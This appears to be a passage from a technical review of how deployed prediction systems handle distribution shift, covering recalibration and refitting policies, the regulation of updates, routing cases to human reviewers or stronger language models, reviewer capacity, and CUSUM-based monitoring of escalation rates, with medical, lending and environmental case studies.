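Adjusting a constant in the model isn't enough when the relationship between features and outcomes changes. When Tanner and colleagues simulated the introduction of a new treatment, refitting the model improved its ranking in one version of the simulation by 0.03 to 0.07 on the c-statistic, while updating the baseline didn't help. But they often couldn't refit the model. In a version where the treatment's effect depended on a rare condition and each quarter brought a new group of patients, they could refit it in only 8% of datasets in the second quarter and 44% in the fourth.

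Bayesian updating did better there. It starts from the old weights and adjusts them only as far as the new data support, so it needs fewer cases than a refit. A "forgetting factor" determines how quickly the old data lose influence.

The same researchers then updated a model of COVID-19 deaths using the records of one million people in the UK, and no method did best throughout. Updating the baseline with data from August to October 2020, when the virus was less common, made the model's predictions for the winter wave worse. There were more than 20 times as many deaths as the updated model predicted, whereas the original model was wrong by a factor of less than two. A full refit was almost exactly right in the same period, probably because it included local infection rates as a feature.

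### Updating only when calibration slips

An operator can also check calibration regularly and update the model only when calibration gets worse. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to records of 34,912 COVID-19 patients from a New York hospital group. Survival to 28 days rose from 77.0% in the patients used to build and first check the models to 89.1% in later patients. The researchers measured calibration over a window of 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the model whenever the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities exceeded 3 percentage points.

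Without updates, the average gap for the 25,677 later patients was 11.9 points. Updating only the constant reduced it to 2.1 points, updating the constant and slope to 1.6, and re-estimating all the weights to 1.4. The AUC stayed between 0.749 and 0.758. Levy and colleagues found similar gains for two other kinds of model, including one built from decision trees, and recommend the smaller updates because these need fewer patients.

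In lending, the evidence favours refitting more. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018. One policy, the triggered one, checked how much borrowers' features had changed and whether performance had fallen below set limits. It recalibrated after a moderate change if calibration was poor, and retrained after a severe one.

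The researchers counted each retraining as 5 units of cost and each recalibration as 1. Volatility is the sum of the average absolute year-to-year changes in AUC and calibration error.

| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retraining every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
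| Triggered updates | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

The triggered policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice in nine years. Those updates cost 7 units, and the total of 12 apparently includes 5 for training the first model. The policy achieved more than half of the improvement in AUC at about a quarter of the cost of yearly retraining. Recalibrating every year reduced the average calibration error but made it vary more. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that isotonic regression, which they refitted each year, is flexible enough to follow short-term noise.

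The case for the triggered policy is weaker than its low volatility suggests. The researchers chose its thresholds by comparing 69 settings on the same nine years, which gave it an advantage over the other policies, and the confidence intervals overlap. Low volatility is also a questionable goal, because a model whose predictions are wrong by 10 points every year has no volatility. Another of those settings required one fewer recalibration and had a lower average calibration error (2.6 points instead of 3.2), but the researchers preferred the less volatile one. All the updating policies also used the previous year's outcomes, so a lender that has to wait longer to see how its loans turn out could not have followed them on this schedule.

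*Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) also supports selective updating. For one type of model, a selective strategy cut the average number of updates from 11.33 to 2.08, and its predictive performance was still among the best in the study.

### When an update helps some groups more than others

An update fitted to the whole population mostly fits its largest group. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, using 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tracked the models from 2014 to 2023 with and without updates. A drift detector triggered an update when calibration worsened, and they used a statistical test to choose the smallest adequate correction. The death model needed two updates, the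 pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

The updates had different effects on the accuracy gaps between groups. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Updates improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three original models. Updates nearly restored this gap to its initial size in the readmission model, partly limited its growth in the death model and made no difference in the pneumonia model.

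In one case, updating the pneumonia model left a wider calibration gap between men and women than leaving it unchanged. Without updates, the model's calibration got worse for men but not for women, which brought the two groups closer together. Updates improved calibration more for men, who made up 91% of the cases. Women were no worse off for this, so a wider gap doesn't always mean an update has harmed someone. But an operator who checks only the overall calibration can't tell whether it has.

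One reply is to fit a separate constant for each group, but collecting enough labels takes longer for small groups. Women had about one in eleven of the operations, so collecting a given number of labels for women would take about eleven times that many operations. Davis and colleagues call for new methods that take account of groups when detecting drift and choosing updates.

Updates can also change who gets flagged. In the same study, updates reduced the readmission model's sensitivity to below its initial level, although the original model's sensitivity had been rising. The researchers had set the cutoff at a predicted risk of 8.8% in 2013. Readmissions then became less common, so the updates probably lowered many patients' scores to below the cutoff.

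### When an update hides a fault

Critics also object that an operator who never looks for the cause of a change may never fix it. In the scanner example, fitting a constant and slope makes the scores accurate again, so a calibration monitor raises no alert. But if the operator escalates the same cases as before, reviewers still get all the extra false alarms.

The damage can be harder to see when a fault affects only some cases. At the music service described earlier, a failed database match made some active subscribers look inactive. Recalibration would lower the scores of everyone who appeared inactive, making them right on average but too high for the active subscribers and too low for those who had stopped listening.

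Advocates can reply that accurate scores limit the damage while engineers look for the fault, and that the updates provide a warning. In the scanner example, the slope suddenly drops from 1 to 0.87, and an operator who reviews every large change would investigate. A fault that develops slowly produces only small changes between versions, so the operator should compare each new version with the original model as well as with the previous one. This is a good reply, but it requires someone to diagnose faults, and part of the approach's appeal was that nobody had to.

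Continual updating also makes a model harder to test. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if a model changes after every case, each version has only the next case to test it on. They propose testing the updating system as a whole by recording each prediction before the outcome is known and measuring accuracy across all the predictions. They acknowledge other drawbacks. A patient whose health has not changed may get a different score from one day to the next. Models that update themselves also rely on routine records, which tend to be less complete than research data. And some uses, such as comparing the results of different hospitals, require a fixed standard.

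### Rules for systems that change after approval

US and EU rules allow updates after approval if the developer has planned them in advance. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a developer describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the developer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

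The guidance is not legally binding. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the plan must specify whether updates are automatic or manual, and that a change needs a new submission if it falls outside the plan or fails the plan's criteria. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are on the market.

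The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. According to Recital 128, that assessment must also have covered the changes. The Act takes effect in stages, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, partly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

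## The case for routing more cases to people or stronger models

Re-weighting and recalibration change a system's scores, but the system still makes the decisions. Advocates of escalation argue that when a system can't handle a case reliably, the safest correction is to let a person or a stronger model decide it. Either one may be able to handle the case, and the operator can send it on without estimating the new mix of outcomes or waiting for labels.

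Escalating only low-confidence cases can miss many errors when the population changes. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, trained a classifier to predict from weather and river-flow data whether the water at one point on the Columbia River would exceed 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. The classifier was wrong on 7.3% of days there, but on 34% to 83% of days when they ran it unchanged at ten other river stations. Chow's rule, a standard policy that escalates cases in which the system has low confidence, escalated only 8% to 36% of days at the new stations, so it missed many errors.

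Yu and colleagues add a gate that measures how far a day's features are from the training data, regardless of the classifier's confidence. If that distance is greater than it is for 95% of training days, their policy, EcoTrust, treats the risk of error as at least 50%. The gate flagged every day at all ten stations, so a reviewer decided every case. The researchers set the penalty for a review at 1, a false alarm at 3 and a missed warm day at 100. With perfect reviewers, EcoTrust had the lowest penalty of any policy at eight of the ten stations.

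In effect, the gate switched the classifier off. That is reasonable for the first days on an unfamiliar river, but it leaves open how good the reviewers have to be, which cases they should get when they can't review them all, and what happens when they run out of time.

### When a review is worth its cost

Yu and colleagues escalate a case if

risk of error × cost of that error > cost of a review + (1 − a) × expected cost of a reviewer's error

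where a is the reviewer's accuracy. If reviewers are perfect, the policy should escalate a day classified as cool when the risk of error exceeds 1%, and a day classified as warm when it exceeds 33%. If reviewers are right 95% of the time, the first threshold rises to about 1.2%. Even at 70% it rises only to 2.7%, because a missed warm day costs so much.

An escalation policy can lower cost and still lower accuracy, because escalation raises accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the system on the cases they receive. On the Columbia River, the classifier was right on 93% of the days that EcoTrust escalated. In simulations, reviewers with 90% accuracy therefore lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. At the new stations, where the classifier was right on only 17% to 66% of days, much less accurate reviewers would have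 raised accuracy. Escalation is easier to justify after a shift has lowered the system's accuracy than before.

Before a shift, routing more cases to reviewers may barely reduce total cost. At the original site, EcoTrust sent 44% of days to perfect reviewers and had a total cost of 0.567 per day, compared with 0.596 for lowering the classifier's own threshold and using no reviewers. Chow's rule had the lowest total cost, 0.416 per day, and escalated 31% of days.

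### Learning when to use the human

An operator who can't escalate every case needs a routing policy to decide which ones go to reviewers. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (Oliver, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called BOT-Orch, which learns while it runs. The paper treats routing as a bandit problem, in which the policy repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the one it chose. In the main test, the options are an AI and a human, and a decision scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

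BOT-Orch keeps a running average r of each option's payouts, in which the latest result has a weight of 10%. It also calculates a penalty W, the distance between the option's outputs and a reference distribution that describes the desired outputs. This is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the reference is 60% malignant and the AI's output is 80% malignant, the distance is 0.2. The policy then chooses at random, with

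probability of choosing option i ∝ exp(η × (rᵢ − λWᵢ))

η controls how strongly the policy favours the better option, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Oliver and colleagues used η = 5 and λ = 3. With these values, if the AI and the human had equal averages but penalties of 0.193 and 0.053 respectively, the policy would choose the human 89% of the time.

Researchers tested BOT-Orch on breast biopsies, with one patient in each of 114 rounds. After round 57, the patients came from a set whose features the researchers had altered by adding random noise and a constant. The AI's accuracy fell from 98.2% on the original patients to 80.7% on the altered ones, while a simulated human's accuracy rose from 88.0% to 94.7%. These figures are averages over 30 runs.

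| Policy | Team accuracy | Share of all patients sent to the human | Share of altered patients sent to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOT-Orch | 99.3% | 19% | 21% |
| BOT-Orch without the penalty | 90.5% | 49% | 49% |
| Standard bandit (UCB1) | 91.9% | 51% | 61% |
| Random choice | 90.5% | 51% | 49% |

Without the penalty, some runs settled on the AI for every patient and others on the human.

BOT-Orch did better than knowledge of the shift alone would allow. A policy that used the AI up to round 57 and the human from then on would have averaged 96.5%. BOT-Orch could beat that because the researchers calculated the penalty from each patient's true diagnosis, setting the AI's penalty to 1 if it was about to misclassify the patient and 0 if it wasn't. Sending the human exactly the patients the AI would get wrong would have given about 99.4%, almost the same as BOT-Orch's score. The test therefore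 shows what routing can achieve with a perfect reference. In deployment, the operator would have to estimate the reference, which Oliver and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult (a later section examines how such estimates fail).

Other features of the test favoured BOT-Orch. The simulated human was better on altered patients than on ordinary ones, and few real doctors would be. Before each new patient arrived, the policy received feedback on whether the previous decision was right. The researchers chose the penalty's weight by comparing results on the same task. With a weight of 1 instead of 3, accuracy was 93.0%.

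The BOT-Orch paper offers a proof that the method's total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of cases. But the proof uses the static standard described earlier, which is too easy to meet when the AI is better before a shift and the human is better after it. The proof also assumes that BOT-Orch updates the weights of both options after every case, which requires knowing how the option not chosen would have done.

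Measured by payouts minus penalties, BOT-Orch scored worse with small penalty weights, between 0.5 and 1.25, than with no penalty. Oliver and colleagues explain that the penalty kept cases away from the human during the first 57 rounds, so the human's running average was low when the shift came. The policy had too little recent evidence about the human to switch in time, a problem that other routing policies share.

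### Reviewers who tire or become unavailable

Reviewers' accuracy can change too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If reviewers in the screening example had the same rates, they would wrongly confirm 16 of the day's 95 false alarms at the early-morning rate and 27 at the late-morning rate.

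Most work on learning to defer, the training of such routing policies, assumes a reviewer whose accuracy never changes. The policy escalates a case if the reviewer is at least as likely as the system to be right about it. Mou and colleagues let the reviewer's chance of being right vary during a work session. In one version, they fit a separate rule for each position in the session. In another, they use a neural network that carries information from case to case, including whether the reviewer's last checked decision was right.

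They tested both versions on small photographs, with simulated reviewers that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. For the annotator with the largest gain, the whole system's accuracy rose from 90.4% with a fixed rule to 93.8% with a rule for each position and 93.7% with the network. For the annotator with the smallest gain, it rose from 93.9% to about 94.8% with either version. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave the network similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last could be due to chance. With chest X-rays, the average AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but they had exaggerated the reviewers' fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

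Most of the improvement on the photographs came from knowing the usual pattern of fatigue. Hiding the reviewers' results from the network reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. When a reviewer's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, those results still added at most 0.58 points. A policy that has stopped sending cases to a tired reviewer also cannot detect when the reviewer has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally escalating a case to check.

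*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that assigns each case to a reviewer or an automatic answer while the cases, the reviewers' accuracy and the list of available reviewers change over time. The policy gets feedback only on the option it chose, so it sometimes chooses at random among all the available options to keep learning about the others. In the basic version, the chance of a random choice at case t is 1/t^(1/3), capped at one half, so it falls to 10% at case 1,000 and 1% at case 1,000,000.

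The bound on total regret over T cases grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where regret is again measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight. In a test on 100,000 news articles, three simulated experts each knew two of four topics and guessed on the others, and the topics they knew changed during the test. The policy mostly chose experts who were right, and its accuracy rose as the test went on.

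The shrinking share of random choices is a weakness if a shift comes late. The screening system would reach its millionth case in under three years. By then, with three reviewers and two automatic answers, a reviewer the policy had stopped using would get about two random cases a day, so it could take weeks to find out that this reviewer had become the best choice. Some random choices would also be automatic answers that ignore the case's features. A hospital would not accept random diagnoses, but it could send a fixed share of extra cases to reviewers instead.

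These studies mostly change either the cases or the reviewers, not both. BOT-Orch's test changed the patients and kept the human's skill on each patient group fixed, while Mou and colleagues changed the reviewers and assumed a stable case population. After a real shift, both can change together, because more escalations mean more work for the same people.

### When escalations exceed capacity

Suppose the reviewers in the screening example can handle 150 cases a day. At first, the system escalates 135 a day on average. Chance alone pushes the number above 150 on about one day in 13, but the reviewers soon catch up. When the share of positives rises to 15%, the system escalates 205 cases a day, and 55 of them join a queue. The table shows what happens if reviewers take the oldest cases first. (Whether such a rise means that the system is failing is a separate question, which the next section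 discusses.)

| Days since the shift | Cases waiting | Wait for a newly escalated case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 0.4 days |
| 10 | 550 | 3.7 days |
| 30 | 1,650 | 11 days |
| 90 | 4,950 | 33 days |

After 30 days, about 966 of the waiting cases are positive, more than the 900 positives the system has wrongly cleared over the same period. If the share of positives then returns to 5%, reviewers can clear only 15 waiting cases a day on top of the new ones, so the queue takes another 110 days to clear. A much smaller shift would also overload them. When more than 7.1% of cases are positive, the system escalates more than the 150 cases a day they can review, and the queue keeps growing.

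A long queue also weakens the methods meant to manage it. After a month, a routing policy that learns from reviewers' decisions would receive each result 11 days late. Tired reviewers make more mistakes. In Deng's fraud-detection scheme, where the same analysts audit automatic approvals, the queue would also take time away from the audits that might show whether the shift was over.

The operator could hire 37% more reviewers or clear some escalated cases without review. If the system cleared 55 at random each day, it would miss another 32 positives, for a total of 62. Reviewing the highest-scoring cases first would help if the scores still ranked cases well. Suppose that, as in the earlier scanner example, half of the escalated positives and a tenth of the escalated negatives have high scores. Reviewers who took all the high-scoring cases and then as many medium-scoring ones as they had time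 for would find 96 positives instead of 88, reducing the total missed to 54.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) treats reviewers' capacity as part of the routing problem. Without capacity limits, a policy would send every case to the best reviewer. The paper's method, DeCCaF, estimates how likely the classifier and each reviewer are to be right about each case, giving more weight to serious errors. It then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to maximize the total of these weighted estimates, while limiting how many cases each reviewer can take. The batch should cover a realistic working period, such as a day, because a workload that is manageable over a month can still be too much on a particular day.

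DeCCaF, a method for distributing alerts between a classifier and human analysts, was tested on synthetic applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated fraud analysts and six combinations of error costs and alert rates. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one typical setting, the cost per 100 alerts was 3.4, compared with 3.6 for an older learning method, 4.0 for random assignment and 4.6 for the classifier alone. In the setting with the lower alert rate and the cheapest false alarms, it did no better than random assignment. The test used a fixed workload, with the classifier and the analysts required to take roughly equal shares of the alerts, so it doesn't show how well DeCCaF would handle a surge.

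Some methods train the classifier and the routing policy together, so that the classifier specializes in the cases it will keep. If reviewers become unavailable in a surge, the classifier then has to decide the cases it learned least about. Alves and colleagues train the two separately for this reason. They also warn that the best analyst may get the hardest cases and end up with a worse record than weaker colleagues. Giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases would allow a fair comparison and show whether anyone's performance had changed.

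The most serious problem is that a shift can make it hard to tell which cases reviewers should see first. Yu and colleagues repeated their test on the ten new rivers with reviewers who had to check exactly 10%, 30% or 50% of days. EcoTrust's advantage almost disappeared. When reviewers were 95% accurate and checked half the days, its cost was 1.773 a day, compared with 1.778 for Chow's rule and 1.865 for no review. At a quota of 30%, another method had the lowest cost. The gate could identify an unfamiliar river, but EcoTrust's risk scores could not reliably pick out the days the classifier would get wrong. An operator with too few reviewers therefore gets much less protection than the results with unlimited review suggest.

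### Routing among language models

Stronger language models don't tire, and operators can usually buy more capacity quickly. The routing policy, usually called a router, has to predict which questions need the stronger model. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, do this by feeding each question to an open model and reading its internal activations before it starts to answer. A small network uses these to predict how likely each candidate model is to answer correctly. The router then picks the model with the highest value of

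λ × probability of a correct answer − (1 − λ) × estimated cost

where λ sets how much accuracy matters relative to cost.

Routing can work very well on familiar kinds of questions. A router choosing among 11 large models was right 10.9 percentage points more often than the best single model and cost 74% less than the most expensive one. In a second pool of nine large and small models, the gain in accuracy was only 1.2 points. Escalation can't help when the strongest model also gets a question wrong, and all nine models failed on 12.8% of the questions. All nine answered another 52.5% correctly, so the choice of model mattered for only about a third of the questions.

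Varshney and colleagues tested two shifts on the second pool. They first trained the router on science and engineering questions and tested it on the humanities and social sciences. Its accuracy was 88.15%, 0.74 points lower than that of a router trained on all subjects. They call this the smallest loss of any router they tried, but two routers with lower accuracy throughout lost only about 0.4 points. The router that was most accurate when trained on all subjects fell from 91.3% to 85.6%. Accuracy on familiar questions may therefore be a poor guide to which router will stay accurate after a shift.

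In a more severe test, the router was trained without any questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and then tested on them. It lost 11.43 points, and its AUC for predicting which models would answer correctly was only 0.64. The alternatives that used only the question text had AUCs of 0.55 or below. The router therefore lost much of its ability to choose between models on hard, unfamiliar questions, which are the ones an operator would most want to escalate.

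One response is to adjust the router as results come in. ConsRoute, another language-model router, does this by updating its thresholds online. A new threshold can correct a router that sends too few questions to the stronger model, but it doesn't make the router better at telling hard questions from easy ones. A router with an AUC of 0.64 would have to send many easy questions to the stronger model to catch most of the hard ones.

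Shift also makes routers harder to evaluate. Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model, but choosing that model by its test score uses information an operator would not have in advance. This matters more when the test contains new categories of questions, because the model that did best on the old categories may not be the best on the new ones. A router can therefore score lower than the best single model on such a test and still score higher than the model an operator would have picked beforehand.

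## Does a rising escalation rate show that the system is failing?

An operator can count escalations immediately, without waiting for labels, so the escalation rate is often the first metric to change after a shift. A rise could mean that the system is failing or that it is finding more real positives, but the operator first needs to know whether the rise is larger than chance would explain.

### Choosing a window

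A rolling escalation rate is the share of the latest w cases that the system escalated. If the true rate is r, the rolling rate has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/w). A longer window therefore makes the rolling rate less noisy, but after a shift the rolling rate takes w new cases to reach its new level.

In the screening example, the true rate rises from 13.5% to 20.5%. Suppose the operator checks after every case and raises an alarm when the rolling rate is three standard errors above 13.5%. The table shows approximate results if cases are independent.

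| Window | Standard error | Alarm limit | Cases from the shift until the average rolling rate reaches the limit | Cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 23.8% | Never | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 16.7% | 460 | 70,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 14.5% | 1,460 | 700,000 |

With a window of 100, the limit is above the new rate, so only a chance run of escalations can set off the alarm. A window of 10,000 takes a day longer than one of 1,000, but it can reliably detect a rise to 15.5%, which the shorter window would detect only by chance. The best window depends on the size of the shift, which the operator doesn't know in advance.

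### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, has no fixed window. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories use it for quality control. The operator keeps a running total W and updates it after every case:

W = max(0, previous W + evidence from the new case)

The evidence is the logarithm of how much likelier the case is at the new rate than at the old one. An escalated case adds ln(0.205/0.135), or 0.418. A cleared case adds ln(0.795/0.865), or −0.084. If W starts at 0 and the next five cases are escalated, cleared, cleared, escalated and cleared, it goes to 0.42, 0.33, 0.25, 0.67 and 0.58. Before the shift, the average case lowers the total by about 0.017, so W keeps returning to 0. After the shift, the average case raises it by 0.0185, and W climbs until it reaches the alarm level. (Vovk and colleagues' version, mentioned earlier, accumulates a gambler's winnings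 in the same way.)

Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the average delay as roughly the alarm level divided by the average evidence per case after the shift. With an alarm level of 12, this is 12/0.0185, or about 650 cases. The average interval between false alarms is at least e¹², or 163,000 cases, which is more than five months of screening. That minimum is very cautious, since a standard approximation puts the interval at about 10 million cases. An operator could therefore lower the level to 8, cut the delay to about 430 cases and still expect around 200,000 cases between false alarms.

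Xie and colleagues also report that a slight variant of CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same false alarm rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that detection speed is limited because each case after the shift supplies a limited amount of evidence on average, and a stricter limit on false alarms requires more evidence before the alarm.

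These results assume that the operator knows both rates. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes a simpler version for when the new rate is unknown. This version subtracts an allowance from the amount by which each measurement exceeds the old average, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level. The allowance is often half a standard deviation, and a common alarm level is four standard deviations. These defaults would fail on single decisions in the screening example, because the allowance would be 17 percentage points, more than the 7-point rise. They work on daily rates, where the allowance is about half a point. The shift would usually set off the alarm on the first day, and false alarms of a rise would occur about once a year.

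A mistake about the old rate can cause many more false alarms. If the operator believed the rate was 13.5% but it was really 15.5%, a CUSUM with an alarm level of 12 would give a false alarm about every 45,000 cases instead of every 10 million. If the real rate was above 16.8%, the CUSUM's total would climb even without a shift. Real cases are also not independent. In the British mammography trial described earlier, Kelly and colleagues found that the women who attended varied substantially from week to week, which made drift hard to detect.

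### Finding out when the change began

CUSUM also estimates when the shift began, using the last time W was 0 before the alarm. For a rise from 13.5% to 20.5%, this estimate is typically off by around 100 cases. An operator who wants a range of plausible dates can use the method in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025), which tests every possible starting point against the data and keeps those it can't reject. The method works with any detector, but it requires a known old distribution or further assumptions. Its coverage guarantee, such as 95%, applies only when the alarm came after a real change. Saha and Ramdas prove that no set of dates up to the alarm can avoid this limit if the detector is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) removes the need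 to know the old or new distribution.

The date when the escalation rate jumped can help the operator find the cause. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a test of a commercial AI on 55,916 screenings in Scotland. At one threshold, the AI's monthly recall rate jumped from 8–13% to 24–39%. The jump came at a different time on each of four X-ray machines, and the image files showed that it coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software. A sudden rise in cancer did not explain the jump, because the first human reader's recall rate and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each of the two software versions.

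Such upgrades are common. For *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected data from 498 British machines and found two to seven software versions in use for each model. A screening service that records the date of every upgrade could check an alarm against those dates in minutes.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused a widely used sepsis model, made by the software company Epic, after nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, including at most one alert per patient per day.

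| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it. Daily alerts increased by 43%, although the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%.

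The first rise came entirely from the smaller census. In week 1, the model raised 10 fewer alerts a day than in week 0, but there were 1,237 fewer patients, so the share went up. The census also accounts for part of the later rise. If daily alerts had stayed at 953, the share in week 3 would still have been 14.4%. The rise in the share therefore overstates the extra work for nurses, but a hospital that tracked only the number of alerts would have missed the change in its patients.

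The remaining 410 extra alerts a day are harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the patients still in hospital were sicker on average. They also cite evidence that more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Many of the extra alerts may therefore have been for patients in danger. But the study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it can't show whether the model was failing. Even accurate alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

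Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version was better at ranking patients by risk, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. Most of the original version's alerts were false even in ordinary times, which makes the nurses' complaint easy to believe. These results don't show how many of the extra alerts in 2020 were false, and nobody has figures for what share of the patients flagged in those weeks had sepsis.

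### Rate and yield together

Multiplying the escalation rate by the escalation yield gives the share of all cases that are correct escalations. Subtracting that share from the escalation rate gives the share that are false alarms. The table applies this to two earlier changes to the screening example, the tripling of positives and the faulty scanner.

| Cause | Escalation rate | Escalation yield | Correct escalations per 1,000 cases | False alarms per 1,000 cases |
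|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 13.5% | 29.6% | 40 | 95 |
| More positives | 20.5% | 58.5% | 120 | 85 |
| More false positives | 18.3% | 21.9% | 40 | 143 |

If the escalation rate and the yield both rise, the system is finding more real positives, though it may also be missing more of them. If the yield falls instead, reviewers are spending more of their time on false alarms.

An operator can also run a CUSUM on the yield. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) uses such charts to monitor the positive predictive value, as the yield is called in medicine. With an alarm level of 12, it would take about 70 reviewed cases, or a few hours of escalations, to detect a jump in the yield from 29.6% to 58.5%. Detecting a drop from 29.6% to 21.9% would take about 800 cases, or more than four days.

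The yield can also differ when the rate is almost the same. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists recalled 37.4 of every 1,000 women when they used AI and 38.3 when they didn't, but 17.9% of the recalled women had cancer in the first group and 14.9% in the second. Someone monitoring only the recall rate would have missed this difference. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that the AI caused the difference.

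Yields are comparable only if the operator always counts the same thing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new Epic model at three hospitals. The share of positive results that were correct was 14.5% when counted once per hospital stay, but about 4% when counted at every hourly check with a requirement that sepsis begin within eight hours. A hospital that switched from the first method to the second would see its yield fall sharply even if its patients and model stayed the same.

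### Other reasons for a change in the rate

The escalation rate may have risen because the operator lowered the threshold. If the screening system then escalated 90% of positives and 16% of negatives, the rate would rise to 19.7% and the yield would fall to 22.8%. Those figures are close to the faulty scanner's, but the system would miss 5 positives a day instead of 10. The operator can't tell a deliberate trade-off from a fault by the rate and yield alone, so they need a dated record of every threshold change.

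A shortage of reviewers can lower the escalation rate. Suppose managers raise the threshold to protect an overworked team, and the system now escalates 70% of positives and 6% of negatives. It misses 15 positives a day, even though the rate falls to 9.2% and the yield rises to 38%, which looks like an improvement. A shortage can also hide a rise in the rate. If reviewers can handle 150 cases a day and the operator counts completed reviews rather than escalations, the measured rate can't exceed 15%, however long the queue gets.

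The escalation rate also depends on when the system checks each case. Tuttle and colleagues found that 13.6% of the sepsis model's predictions in a patient's first two hours were high enough to trigger an alert, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. A hospital that admits more patients for short stays will therefore have a higher rate per prediction, even if the patients are no sicker. Muting repeat alerts lowers the rate, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later correct ones.

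A routing policy that learns can respond to harder cases by raising the escalation rate. In the biopsy test described earlier, BOT-Orch sent about 17% of the original patients to the human and 21% of the altered ones, who were harder for the AI. Such a rise is evidence that the AI has become less accurate and that the policy is responding correctly.

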